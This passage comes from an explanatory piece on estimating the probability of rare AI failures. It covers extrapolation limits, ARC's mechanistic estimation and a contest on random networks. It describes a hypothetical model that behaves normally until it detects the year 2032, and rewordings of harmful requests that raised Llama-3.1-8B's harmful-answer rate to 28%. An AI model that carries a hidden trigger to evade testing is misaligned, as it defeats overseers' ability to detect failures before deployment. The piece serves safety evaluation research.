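Extrapolation fails when rare failures have a different cause from the near-failures in the test. In *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) imagines a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Suppose a similar trigger appears in one query in a million and always causes a failure. A test of 1,000 queries has a 0.1% chance of including the trigger, so the ten riskiest queries would almost certainly be ordinary, and a curve fitted to them would not account for it. A billion queries would then produce about 1,000 failures that the curve did not predict. QLD could miss them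 too, because it only recombines activations from the sampled inputs.

Wu and Hilton suggest looking for such triggers with a distribution of inputs broad enough to give at least a tiny probability to anything the model could encounter in use. The estimate would then have to be accurate for extremely small probabilities, and the definition of a catastrophe would have to be strict enough that a harmless model could not satisfy it by accident.

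A change in what users ask can matter just as much. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each harmful request in 25 ways without trying to trick the target model. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Llama-3.1-8B's chance of a harmful answer was about one in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the worst rewording. By applying extreme value theory to a random 30% of the rewordings, they could still predict the highest risk among the other 70%. But this was an easy test, since most requests would have had rewordings in both groups and the second group was little more than twice as large. Jones and colleagues did not test a change in the kind of query.

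The definition of a failure may also change. Liu and colleagues lowered the threshold for calling a story toxic, which made toxic stories about seven times as common. The versions that used activations had errors of only 1% to 2% when they reused the old samples, but two methods that had concentrated on the original kind of toxic story gave estimates about 60% too low.

The calculation by the Alignment Research Center (ARC) has a more basic limitation, because training gives a network structure that random weights lack. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that the method can safely ignore particular high-order departures from a bell curve in a random network, but that these may become important in a trained one. ARC hopes to record this structure as it develops during training and pass it to the estimator. Inspecting the finished weights may not be enough. Most cryptographers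 believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs, and the same could be true of a network.

How to describe such structure is an open problem. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) writes that ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial case, and that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag". ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd are running a contest to find better methods for random networks. It starts with networks with eight hidden layers, the depth at which ARC's own method began to perform worse than sampling.
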